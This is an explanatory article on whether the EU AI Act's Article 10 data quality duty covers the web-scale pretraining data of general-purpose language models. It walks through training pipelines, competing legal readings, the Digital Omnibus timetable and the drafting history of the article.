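# Can general-purpose AI models meet legal requirements on training data quality?

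## How general-purpose models are trained and what the EU AI Act says about their data

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data, can do many different tasks and can serve as a component of many products. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers train on trillions of words, largely from the public web. The best-known legal requirement on the quality of training data is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the data to be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The drafters wrote Article 10 with purpose-built systems in mind, such as software that ranks job applicants. It is much less clear how the article could apply to a large part of the web, collected for no single purpose.

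### From web crawl to trained model

Developers usually start gathering training text with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, regularly archives billions of web pages. It is harder to find out what developers do with the pages afterwards. According to the same guide, companies usually share little more than the date collection stopped, the size of the corpus and its main sources. Companies that publish a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) do not necessarily publish its training data.

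A few teams publish everything. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released the full training data of a family of language models, along with the code and intermediate versions. Its documentation and other developers' partial accounts describe roughly the same sequence of training steps.

Text extraction comes first. Pages arrive as HTML, the code from which a browser builds text, menus, advertisements and links. Extraction software keeps the main text and throws the rest away. The choice of software has a visible effect on what survives. In an experiment that *AICC* (2025) describes, researchers extracted text from web pages once with a parser built on an AI model and once with an existing tool, then put both results through identical cleaning. One corpus came out at 372 billion tokens and the other at 317 billion. (A token is the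 unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.)

Next, a classifier guesses the language of each document. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) starts with a fast, coarse filter that discards pages obviously in the wrong language. A more careful classifier, FastText, then checks the remaining pages; on a standard benchmark it recognised 98.4 percent of the Chinese texts and all of the English ones. A later quality score penalises any pages in the wrong language that get through. Developers choose which languages to keep. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, they kept only web documents that the classifier confidently labelled English or Chinese.

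The web also contains many copies, which deduplication removes. Software can easily find identical documents by computing a short fingerprint of each one and comparing the fingerprints. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. A common method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short word sequences. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. MinHash reduces each set to a short list of numbers, chosen so that the proportion of matching numbers in two lists estimates this ratio, which makes the comparison feasible across billions of documents. Both methods can miss text repeated within otherwise different pages. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu listing the months of the year, which occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and which the team could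 find only by searching for exact repeated strings.

Filtering, the removal of documents by rule or by automatic classifier, can happen before or after this. Simple rules drop pages that are very short or repetitive, and blacklists block known malicious or unsafe sites. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, also describes removing personally identifiable information. Many teams now also have a model score each document. The JoyAI team scores qualities including factual accuracy, coherence, grammar and density of information. The Index team preferred plain rules for most of its corpus, arguing that a scoring model would introduce its own biases. With either method, developers want data from which a model learns well, and the JoyAI report justifies its strict filtering by the gain in learning efficiency. This idea of quality is narrower than the AI Act's, which concerns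 the people a system will affect.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. Of these, 38.7 billion remained when deduplication began and 9.7 billion remained at the end, less than 4 percent of the original crawl. With the other sources added, the cleaned text amounted to about 9 trillion tokens. The web portion of K2-V2 is similar in size, with about 6.4 billion documents averaging 544 words, or about 3.5 trillion words in all. Reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take over 26,000 years.

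Developers choose the proportions in which they mix sources, so the training data does not simply reflect the makeup of the web. For Olmo 3, the team added academic papers in PDF form to the web text and repeated high-scoring documents to give them more weight. The resulting training mix was about 6 trillion tokens. JoyAI's sources are web pages, code, PDFs and synthetic (model-generated) text. The Index corpus has a four-to-five ratio of Chinese to English, and 6 percent of it is code.

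Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions, using much smaller and more deliberately chosen datasets: examples of good responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose results a program can often check. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

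The Olmo team's aims for its model included reasoning, coding and general chat. The team did not have to determine whether someone would later use the model to sort job applications.

### The two tracks of the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about AI systems, with duties that grow with the risk of their use. The chapter on general-purpose models came later, when the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) amended the proposal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024 with separate rules for systems and models. A system is the product somebody uses, such as a recruitment tool. A model is the component inside it that makes predictions, often built by another company.

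On the systems track, the Act sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit applicants. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, must then meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These cover matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and, in Article 10, data.

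Providers of general-purpose models must comply with Article 53 instead. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build systems on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission describes as the most advanced models, to evaluate them and reduce their large-scale risks. Article 53 does not require the training data to be good, so on its wording a provider can meet the duty to summarise by honestly summarising a badly skewed corpus.

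### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces the version now in force, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. That version has five paragraphs, numbered 1 to 4 and 6.

Paragraph 1 covers high-risk systems that involve training a model with data. It requires providers to develop these systems "on the basis of training, validation and testing data sets" that meet the criteria in the following paragraphs. The model learns from training data, and developers use validation data to tune it and testing data to measure its performance.

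Paragraph 2 is about process. Providers must have data governance practices suited to the system's intended purpose, which is the use they state for it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The practices must deal with:

- (a) design choices;
- (b) how the data were collected and where they came from, and for personal data the original reason for collecting them;
- (c) preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating;
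- (d) assumptions, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available;
- (f) possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- (g) measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- (h) gaps or shortcomings that stand in the way of compliance, and ways to address them.

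Paragraph 3 contains the data quality duty. Judged by the system's intended purpose, data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable with regard to the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these requirements with a single data set or a combination of several.

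Under paragraph 4, the data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional circumstances in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires. For systems that involve no training, such as those that follow hand-written rules, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the testing data.

Paragraph 5 used to let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced it with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. Providers of other AI systems and of models may now process such data for the same purpose under the same safeguards, but the article expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

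The Omnibus did not change paragraphs 2, 3 and 4, each of which refers to the intended purpose. This makes the quality terms workable for a recruitment tool, since one can ask whether the data represent the applicants it will rank. A corpus of web pages can't be judged this way until somebody builds a product on the model trained on it.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus mainly delayed when the rules apply. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) originally scheduled Article 10 to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union said it moved both dates because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

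The law setting the delay entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date for Annex III systems. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The research service's timeline puts adoption on 29 May 2026, but a footnote in the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

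The Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates on which those duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them began. The Commission's answers to common questions (European Commission, 2025) add a later date for older models.

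| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Same duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 8 to 15 for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 8 to 15 for AI in regulated products |

A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect for its category is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If at least one unit of a type was lawfully on sale before that date, the provider may keep selling identical units. Systems meant for public authorities are not exempt, but their providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. As of December 2026, the data quality duty does not yet bind anyone, but the Commission can already enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose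 models.

A company that builds a CV-sorting tool on a language model licensed from a large developer is the provider of a high-risk system and will have to comply with Article 10 from December 2027. But most of the text used to train the tool is in a pretraining corpus that the company did not assemble and probably cannot inspect. The developer has the corpus, but its duties under Articles 53 and 55 do not require the data to be representative, complete or free of errors. The Act sets a quality duty for training data only in its rules on AI systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the words "on the basis of" in Article 10(1) extend that duty to the web-scale data used to train general-purpose models.

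## Whether the data quality duty covers pretraining data

Suppose a bank licenses a language model and, without changing it, builds a tool that ranks job applicants by having the model compare each CV with the job description. As the provider of a high-risk system, the bank must comply with Article 10, but it is unclear whether that makes the bank responsible for the quality of the developer's pretraining data.

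Article 10 has at least three possible readings. On the all-data reading, the duty covers all the data used to train the model. On the test-data reading, a provider that trains nothing is responsible only for the data it uses to test its system. On the own-data reading, a provider is responsible for the data it chose itself, for example for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller data set). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which reading is correct, and it is unlikely to do so before the duty starts to apply in December 2027.

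### The all-data reading

The argument for this reading has three premises:

1. Article 10(1) covers high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". A tool built on a language model does so, whoever trained the model.
2. Article 3 defines training data as data used to train an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. Pretraining fits all of a language model's parameters, and later stages only adjust them.
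3. Under Article 10(1), training data sets must meet the quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used". There is no exception for data that another company collected.

If all three hold, the pretraining corpus has to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose of ranking the bank's applicants.

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because the definition mentions training a system and the Act distinguishes systems from models. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) quotes Recital 97, from the Act's explanatory preamble, according to which a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. One could therefore argue that the developer trained a model and nobody trained the bank's system. But a user interface has no learnable parameters, so if fitting a model's parameters did not count as training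 a system, the definition would cover almost nothing. Article 10 would not even apply to the purpose-built recruitment software its drafters had in mind.

A second objection is that legislators gave model providers their own chapter of the Act and put no data quality duty in it. The all-data reading would impose one indirectly, since every customer with a high-risk product would have to demand good data from the developer. This objection has some force, but the duty would arise only where somebody uses the model in a high-risk system, and the legislators who added the chapter on models did not add an exception for models to Article 10.

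The documentation rules also fit the all-data reading rather well. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, model providers must tell downstream providers (companies that build systems on a model) what type of data they used for training, where it came from and how they curated it. This is partly to help downstream providers meet their own obligations. A company with no responsibility for pretraining data would have less need to know where it came from, although the information could still help it assess risks under Article 9.

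The more serious problem is practical, because the all-data reading places the duty on the bank rather than the developer. Hacker and Holweg argue for broad duties on model developers by appealing to the principle of the least-cost avoider, under which the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For flaws in a pretraining corpus, that is clearly the developer. Recital 67 offers a partial solution by allowing providers to rely on third parties that certify data governance and the integrity of data sets. A developer could let an auditor inspect its corpus and pass the certificate on to customers without showing them the data. But the auditor would have to certify that the corpus is suitable for each high-risk use a customer might have, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams or assessing borrowers.

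### The test-data reading

Article 10(6) applies the criteria only to testing data if the development of a high-risk AI system does not use techniques that involve training a model. The bank writes instructions for the model, connects it to a database of applicants and tests the result, but it does not train a model. On the test-data reading, the development of the bank's system therefore uses no training techniques, and the criteria apply only to its test data.

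The argument depends on whether "not using" describes the development or the systems. The bank qualifies if it describes the development, but probably not if it describes the systems, because the bank's system contains a model produced by training. The grammar allows both readings. Paragraph 1 supports the second, since it plainly refers to systems that use training techniques, and paragraph 6 seems to be its counterpart. Together, the two paragraphs would then divide all high-risk systems into those that rely on training and those that do not.

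The test-data reading also has an odd consequence outside general-purpose AI. A software company might buy a model that can only score CVs, which its maker trained on one employer's past hiring decisions, then add an interface and sell the tool. The company would not have to answer for the hiring data, because it trained nothing. The model's maker would not have to either, because the model is not general-purpose and Article 53 does not apply to it. Nobody would then have a duty under the Act to check the kind of data the drafters wrote Article 10 to cover.

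Even so, companies have good reason to prefer this reading, and a recent compliance toolkit appears to rest on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents the toolkit, which was developed with compliance staff and software developers at a bank. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The paper considers a system that extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist for human recruiters to choose from. The system uses another company's general-purpose model at several of these stages, without further training or fine-tuning.

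The toolkit's version of Article 10(3) drops training and validation data and applies the quality criteria only to testing data. The questions cover, for example, whether the test data match the expected pool of applicants, reflect the languages and education systems of the region where recruiters will use the tool, and are sufficient for statistically meaningful comparisons between groups. Another question is whether the provider also considered a design that would have allowed training.

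Pretraining data does come in indirectly. One question is whether the tests are good enough to reveal biases that derive from upstream data sources. The provider thus has to look for the effects of a skewed corpus in the tool's rankings but never has to show that the corpus itself meets the criteria. Punzi and colleagues explain that they kept only the obligations relevant to their scenario, which presupposes something like the test-data reading more than it argues for it. (The toolkit also still includes the old Article 10(5).)

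This approach may not be bad for applicants. A well-designed test can show that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, whatever the cause, which someone reading the pretraining corpus probably could not predict. But the approach is a doubtful interpretation of Article 10(6).

### The own-data reading

The own-data reading is a compromise. It would make the bank responsible for a fine-tuning set that it put together but not for the developer's corpus. One can support it with three observations:

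1. Article 10(2) requires practices concerning design choices, collection, preparation and assumptions. Only a company that makes decisions about the data can follow such practices.
2. Article 10(3) measures data against an intended purpose, and the pretraining corpus had no such purpose when the developer assembled it.
3. Elsewhere, the Act limits a company's duties to its own contribution. Under Recital 109, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model has the duties of a model provider only for the modification, including any new training data.

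Academic proposals for dividing up duties take a similar approach. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that responsibility should follow control, and the model's developer controls the selection of training data. Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the base model under general conditions and the company that adapts it to test the adapted model in its context of use. Both proposals are sensible, but they leave open who must ensure that the training corpus is good. Teichmann lists data governance among model providers' duties under Article 53, which would settle the question, but Article 53 contains no such duty.

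The three observations are also weaker than they look. Paragraph 2 is about practices, but paragraph 3 describes the data sets, and a data set is equally unrepresentative whoever chose it. Once the bank has stated a purpose, one can ask whether the corpus suits it, even if the developer never considered that purpose. Recital 109 concerns the duties of model providers, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot create an exception to it. The example of the ready-made scoring model also counts against the observations, since its buyer chose a model and had no say in the data. One could reply that anyone who selects a model also selects its training data, but the bank selected its model too, so this reply would make the bank responsible for the pretraining corpus.

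Of the three readings, the all-data reading has the most support in the text and the own-data reading has the least. But the own-data reading is the easiest to comply with, because it requires only what companies can do. Authorities may well enforce something close to it, at least at first.

### What a downstream provider can find out

On the all-data reading, the bank must vouch for a corpus it has never seen, and whether it can do so depends heavily on what the developer must disclose. Annex XI of the Act lists the documentation that a model provider must keep for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XII lists what the provider must give to downstream providers such as the bank. Punzi and colleagues describe Annex XII's list as a strict subset of Annex XI's. The bank receives high-level information about the model,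 how the developer built it and where the data came from. Only authorities can obtain the detailed account of the training process, the reasons for the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

Article 10(2) also requires a high-risk provider's data governance to cover design choices and assumptions. If the all-data reading is right, the bank must explain decisions about the corpus, while the developer has to explain its reasoning only to the authorities.

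Article 53(1)(b) limits even the shorter list by letting model providers protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The exemption for open-source models covers the Annex XII documentation, so a bank that chose an open model might receive less paperwork than one that licensed a closed model. But it could examine the open model's weights and, in rare cases such as Olmo 3, the training data.

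The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance, includes a standard documentation form. Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely keeps to the two annexes and so does not close the gap. Veale and Quintais (2025) are more critical in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, where they find significant omissions and misstatements in the code. They also argue that the scope of the Act's rules on models creates loopholes, including for open-source models and for fine-tuning along the value chain.

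The Act relies on contracts for anything beyond Annex XII. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Teichmann seems fairly confident that this will work, noting that companies can ask the model's developer for more information where gaps remain. Punzi and colleagues are less confident, because model developers have the expertise, the data and most of the bargaining power. Citing *Upstream, Downstream, and In Between* (2025), a study by Ebers and Vargas Penagos of the value chain under EU law, they add that even justified protection of trade secrets leaves a downstream provider with less evidence to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for such contracts, but it had not published any when Punzi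 and colleagues wrote.

A bank with little bargaining power will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. If those terms give it no access to evidence about the corpus, under the all-data reading it must either find a more open supplier or not offer the tool. One could defend this reading as a way to reward developers who disclose more, but today it would probably rule out most leading closed models for high-risk uses.

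### When the model's developer is the provider

So far the developer has only been a supplier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would often put it in the bank's position. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model. If the provider's instructions, contracts, marketing and technical documents present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding the uses in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

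Suppose a developer markets its chatbot as an assistant for any kind of office work, including going through job applications. Under paragraph 12, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Articles 8 to 15. It cannot use the exemption in Article 10(6) because it trained the model itself. The test-data reading therefore does not help it, however the grammar is read. The duty covers the pretraining corpus under both the all-data and own-data readings, since the developer also chose that data.

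The developer might still argue that it collected the corpus for a model, not a high-risk system, and that only data chosen for the high-risk use should count. Article 3(68) makes this argument difficult because it defines a downstream provider as one that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's. The developer is then both a model provider and a system provider, and Punzi and colleagues point out that such a company has both sets of obligations.

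Paragraph 12 has limits, however. It applies to systems, so a developer that only licenses its model to the bank does not come under Article 10 because of what the bank builds. A developer can also stay out by excluding high-risk uses clearly in all its materials. Responsibility may then pass to the customer under Article 25(1), by which a company takes on the duties of a provider in three situations:

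- (a) it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- (b) it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- (c) it changes the intended purpose of another system, which can be a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Hacker and Holweg illustrate the last of these with a human resources department that uses ChatGPT for an initial screening of a few candidates. The company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results and the rest of the process involves no AI. Few such departments are likely to realise this.

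Under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, the original provider must help the new one with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion therefore frees the developer from Article 10 and from the duty to hand over documentation. A company that ignores the exclusion takes on all the provider's duties without a right under Article 25(2) to the developer's help in meeting them.

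The draft classification guidelines are not binding, though Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. The consultation on them closed on 23 June 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that month that there was no formal timetable for adopting them, although the European Commission planned to do so before the high-risk rules apply. In a footnote to the draft, the Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither those nor the final classification guidelines appear to have been published by early December 2026.

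### The CV-ranking tool in three versions

The differences between the readings are easiest to see if one keeps the use the same and changes who trains what.

| Version of the tool | All-data reading | Test-data reading | Own-data reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank uses another company's model unchanged | Developer's training data and bank's test data | Bank's test data | Bank's test data |
| Bank fine-tunes the model first | The same, plus fine-tuning data | Exemption unavailable | Fine-tuning data and test data |
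| Model's developer offers the tool | All training and test data | Exemption unavailable | All training and test data |

If the bank uses the model unmodified, it is the provider of the system but not of the model. On two of the readings, it can comply on its own. It needs test applications that resemble those it expects to receive, with enough applicants from each group to reveal differences in treatment. Punzi and colleagues also suggest, for example, removing particular details from CVs and checking how the scores change. On the all-data reading, such testing is still necessary but not sufficient, because no test on applicants can establish what the pretraining corpus contains.

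The bank might also put twenty old applications into its instructions to the model as examples of good and bad candidates. These examples could affect the rankings considerably, but they do not change the model's parameters, so they are not training data under any of the readings. The bank would have to deal with them through risk management and testing.

If the bank fine-tunes the model on a million past applications and its recruiters' decisions about them, the tool may suit the bank's needs better, but it may also reproduce any prejudices the recruiters had. Because the bank has now trained a model, it can no longer rely on Article 10(6), and the fine-tuning data must meet the quality criteria.

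The test-data reading does not settle whether the pretraining corpus must also meet Article 10's quality requirements once a bank fine-tunes a model. If it must, a short training run makes the bank responsible for trillions of tokens for which it previously had no responsibility. If only the bank's own data must meet the requirements, this is the own-data reading. The test-data reading is therefore incomplete as an account of Article 10. Combining the two readings also creates an awkward incentive, since a bank that fine-tunes a model to make it less biased takes on duties that it would avoid by leaving the model alone.

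According to the European Commission, fine-tuning would make the bank a provider of the model, with duties under Article 53, only if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a given model, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so with a model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, the bank would need about 2 trillion to reach the threshold. A million applications of 1,000 tokens each would contain 1 billion tokens, so a single pass through them would use about one two-thousandth of the necessary computation.

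Hacker and Holweg think computation alone is a poor test, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They would combine the threshold with a structured check for serious new risks. A company that fine-tuned a model on demographically skewed data could then become a model provider even if it had used far less than a third of the original computation. But their proposal concerns only the duties of model providers. Article 10 has no such threshold, so it covers the bank's fine-tuning data even if the bank trains on only a thousand CVs.

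If the model's developer sells the CV-ranking tool itself, the system is high-risk because of its stated purpose, regardless of paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. The data quality duty covers the pretraining corpus under both remaining readings. Annex XII and Article 25(4) no longer matter much, because the developer has the data and its filtering records. It would still have to show that several trillion words, mostly from web pages unrelated to recruitment, are sufficiently representative for ranking job applicants.

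## How the wording was softened, and what industry objected to

A provider defending a web-scale corpus will rely on two qualifiers in Article 10(3), "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Neither was in the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The Council and Parliament each softened this requirement differently, and the final text combines their changes.

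### Four versions of Article 10(3)

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament its own on 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's wording. All four versions require relevant data but differ on almost everything else.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
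| Representative | Yes | Yes | Sufficiently | Sufficiently |
| Free of errors | Yes | To the best extent possible | "Appropriately vetted for errors" | To the best extent possible |
| Complete | Yes | To the best extent possible | As complete as possible | To the best extent possible |
| Judged by intended purpose | Only in a recital | Only in a recital | Yes | Yes |
| Labels mentioned | No | No | Yes | Only in a recital |

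The Commission's version was a little less absolute than it looks, because the accompanying recital called for data "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. But the article itself did not include "sufficiently". The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 10, the same maximum as for AI practices that the Act bans outright and higher than for any other requirement on high-risk systems. The final law lowered the maximum to €15 million or 3 percent.

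Parliament's wording on errors was the mildest of the four, because a provider that had vetted its data properly would have complied even if many errors remained. Parliament also wanted the quality criteria to apply only as far as technically feasible for the market segment or scope of application. The negotiators rejected both ideas. They took the Council's wording on errors and completeness, and Parliament's on representativeness and purpose.

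They also rejected a sentence that could have settled the dispute about pretraining. Under Parliament's proposal, developers using techniques that need no labelled data, such as unsupervised learning, would have had to use "data sets such as for testing and verification" that met the criteria. The sentence is poorly drafted, but it probably meant that the criteria would not apply to unlabelled training data. Language models learn from unlabelled text in pretraining, so their developers could have claimed the exemption.

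A negotiating table in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 25 September, leaves the sentence out of the draft agreement. This supports the all-data reading, on which the duty covers pretraining data, because legislators could have adopted an exemption and did not. The support is weak because they may have dropped the sentence only because it was unclear.

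The same document lists paragraph 3 as provisionally agreed at technical level, while the rules on foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models) were still open. The negotiators therefore chose the data quality wording before they knew how the Act would treat foundation models, the models to which that wording is hardest to apply.

### The objections from industry

From 2021 on, companies and trade associations objected to the Commission's wording. They argued that no large data set is perfect, that errors can be useful, and that the company building a system may not hold the data.

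Read literally, the 2021 article would have put a provider in breach over a single wrong date. But a million job applications will contain wrong dates and duplicate entries, and people who correct them will make mistakes of their own. Parliament's industry committee seems to have noticed this problem early. In a draft opinion, its rapporteur called for "high but realistic standards" for data (European Parliament, 2022).

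One can defend the strict wording on the grounds that authorities rarely enforce absolute rules to the letter, and that the recital already pointed towards a sensible reading. A better argument is that a qualifier lets a company decide for itself how much it could have cleaned its data, while the people its system ranks bear the consequences of errors. For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, providers assess their own compliance before they sell a system. An absolute rule would leave less room for excuses, but a company facing a large fine for any error would also have a reason not to look for errors, or at least not to record them.

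A more technical objection is that some errors are useful. Developers sometimes add noise to training data on purpose. For example, they may mix traffic noise into clean recordings to train a speech recogniser that people will use in the street. Likewise, a CV-ranking tool trained only on perfectly spelt applications may handle a misspelt one badly. If every departure from a clean original counts as an error, a legal duty to remove errors would make these systems less robust.

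This objection is much weaker if one judges errors by the system's purpose. Real applicants make spelling mistakes, so a misspelt CV accurately represents what the tool will receive, but a record that lists a rejected applicant as hired is wrong for any purpose. The final text supports this answer better than the Commission's text did, because Parliament moved the reference to the intended purpose into the article. Recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, also says that the duty should not affect privacy-preserving techniques. A provider may therefore remove names or blur personal details, even though this makes the data less complete or less exact. The recital does not mention noise that developers add for robustness.

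The softer wording helps companies that do not hold the data least. A bank that licenses a language model can say that it could not correct the developer's corpus. But "to the best extent possible" applies only to the requirements that data be free of errors and complete. If the duty covers pretraining data at all, the bank must still show that the corpus is relevant and sufficiently representative, and doing its best would not excuse a failure.

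### Article 28b and the move to disclosure

Legislators could have avoided the bank's problem by placing a data duty on the model's developer, and at one point both the Council and Parliament wanted something like this. The Council initially took the opposite view. A compromise text from its Slovenian presidency, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. By 2022, the Council's position was that the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, should apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, once the Commission had adapted the requirements to them.

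Parliament chose to put separate duties in a new Article 28b. Paragraph 2(b) would have limited developers of foundation models to data sets "subject to appropriate data governance measures for foundation models". These measures included examining whether the sources were suitable, looking for possible biases and mitigating them. The duty would have applied whether the developer sold the model, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence.

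Article 28b would have made the developer directly responsible for its pretraining data, regardless of what customers built. It was milder than Article 10(3) because it did not require the data to be representative, complete or free of errors. A developer that had examined its sources and dealt with the biases it found could have complied even if its corpus was still heavily skewed towards English. But an authority could at least have asked what the developer had done about the skew.

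In June 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined how close developers were to complying with Parliament's draft. They chose 12 of its requirements that they could assess from public information, including ones on data sources, data governance and copyrighted data. They scored one leading model from each of ten providers, giving 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. Only BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project led by Hugging Face, reached 75 percent of the maximum. The models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha scored below 25 percent. Few providers disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data.

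Because the team relied on public information, a developer with excellent but secret data practices would have scored badly. The results are better evidence of how little companies disclosed in 2023 than of how good their data were. They also concern models that developers have since replaced and a draft that never became law.

Negotiators dropped Article 28b in the final talks. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers. A December document, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), would have exempted openly released models from all but a few listed duties.

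The negotiators met behind closed doors, so one can only infer why they settled on disclosure. It was probably the easiest compromise, since it demanded less of developers than a duty to improve their data and still gave Parliament a binding rule. It was also already in Parliament's draft, where Article 28b(4) required developers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. The final law extended this to all training content.

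A trace of the data governance duty remains in Annex XI's list of what developers must document. The list includes measures to detect unsuitable data sources and methods to detect identifiable biases, "where applicable". Parliament would have required developers to take such measures, but the final law only requires them to describe any they took.

### What "to the best extent possible" requires

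Lawyers distinguish duties of effort from duties of result. A doctor who treats a patient competently has usually done what the law requires even if the patient dies, while a courier who promises delivery has to deliver. Parliament's "appropriately vetted for errors" was clearly a duty of effort, and the Commission's "free of errors" was a duty of result. The final text falls between the two but is closer to a duty of result, because it describes the data sets rather than the provider's work. A provider that spent a year cleaning its data has not met the requirement if it missed errors that a standard tool would have caught. A provider that bought an excellent data set and did nothing further may have met it, although Article 10(2) would still require proper data governance.

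It is harder to decide what counts as possible. Cost must matter to some degree, because EU law generally requires burdens to be proportionate to their aim. The most literal interpretation ignores cost and would include anything physically possible, such as having people read the web portion of K2-V2's corpus. At 250 words a minute, that would take 130,000 people a year and, at €20 an hour, cost about €4.7 billion, which no authority could reasonably demand.

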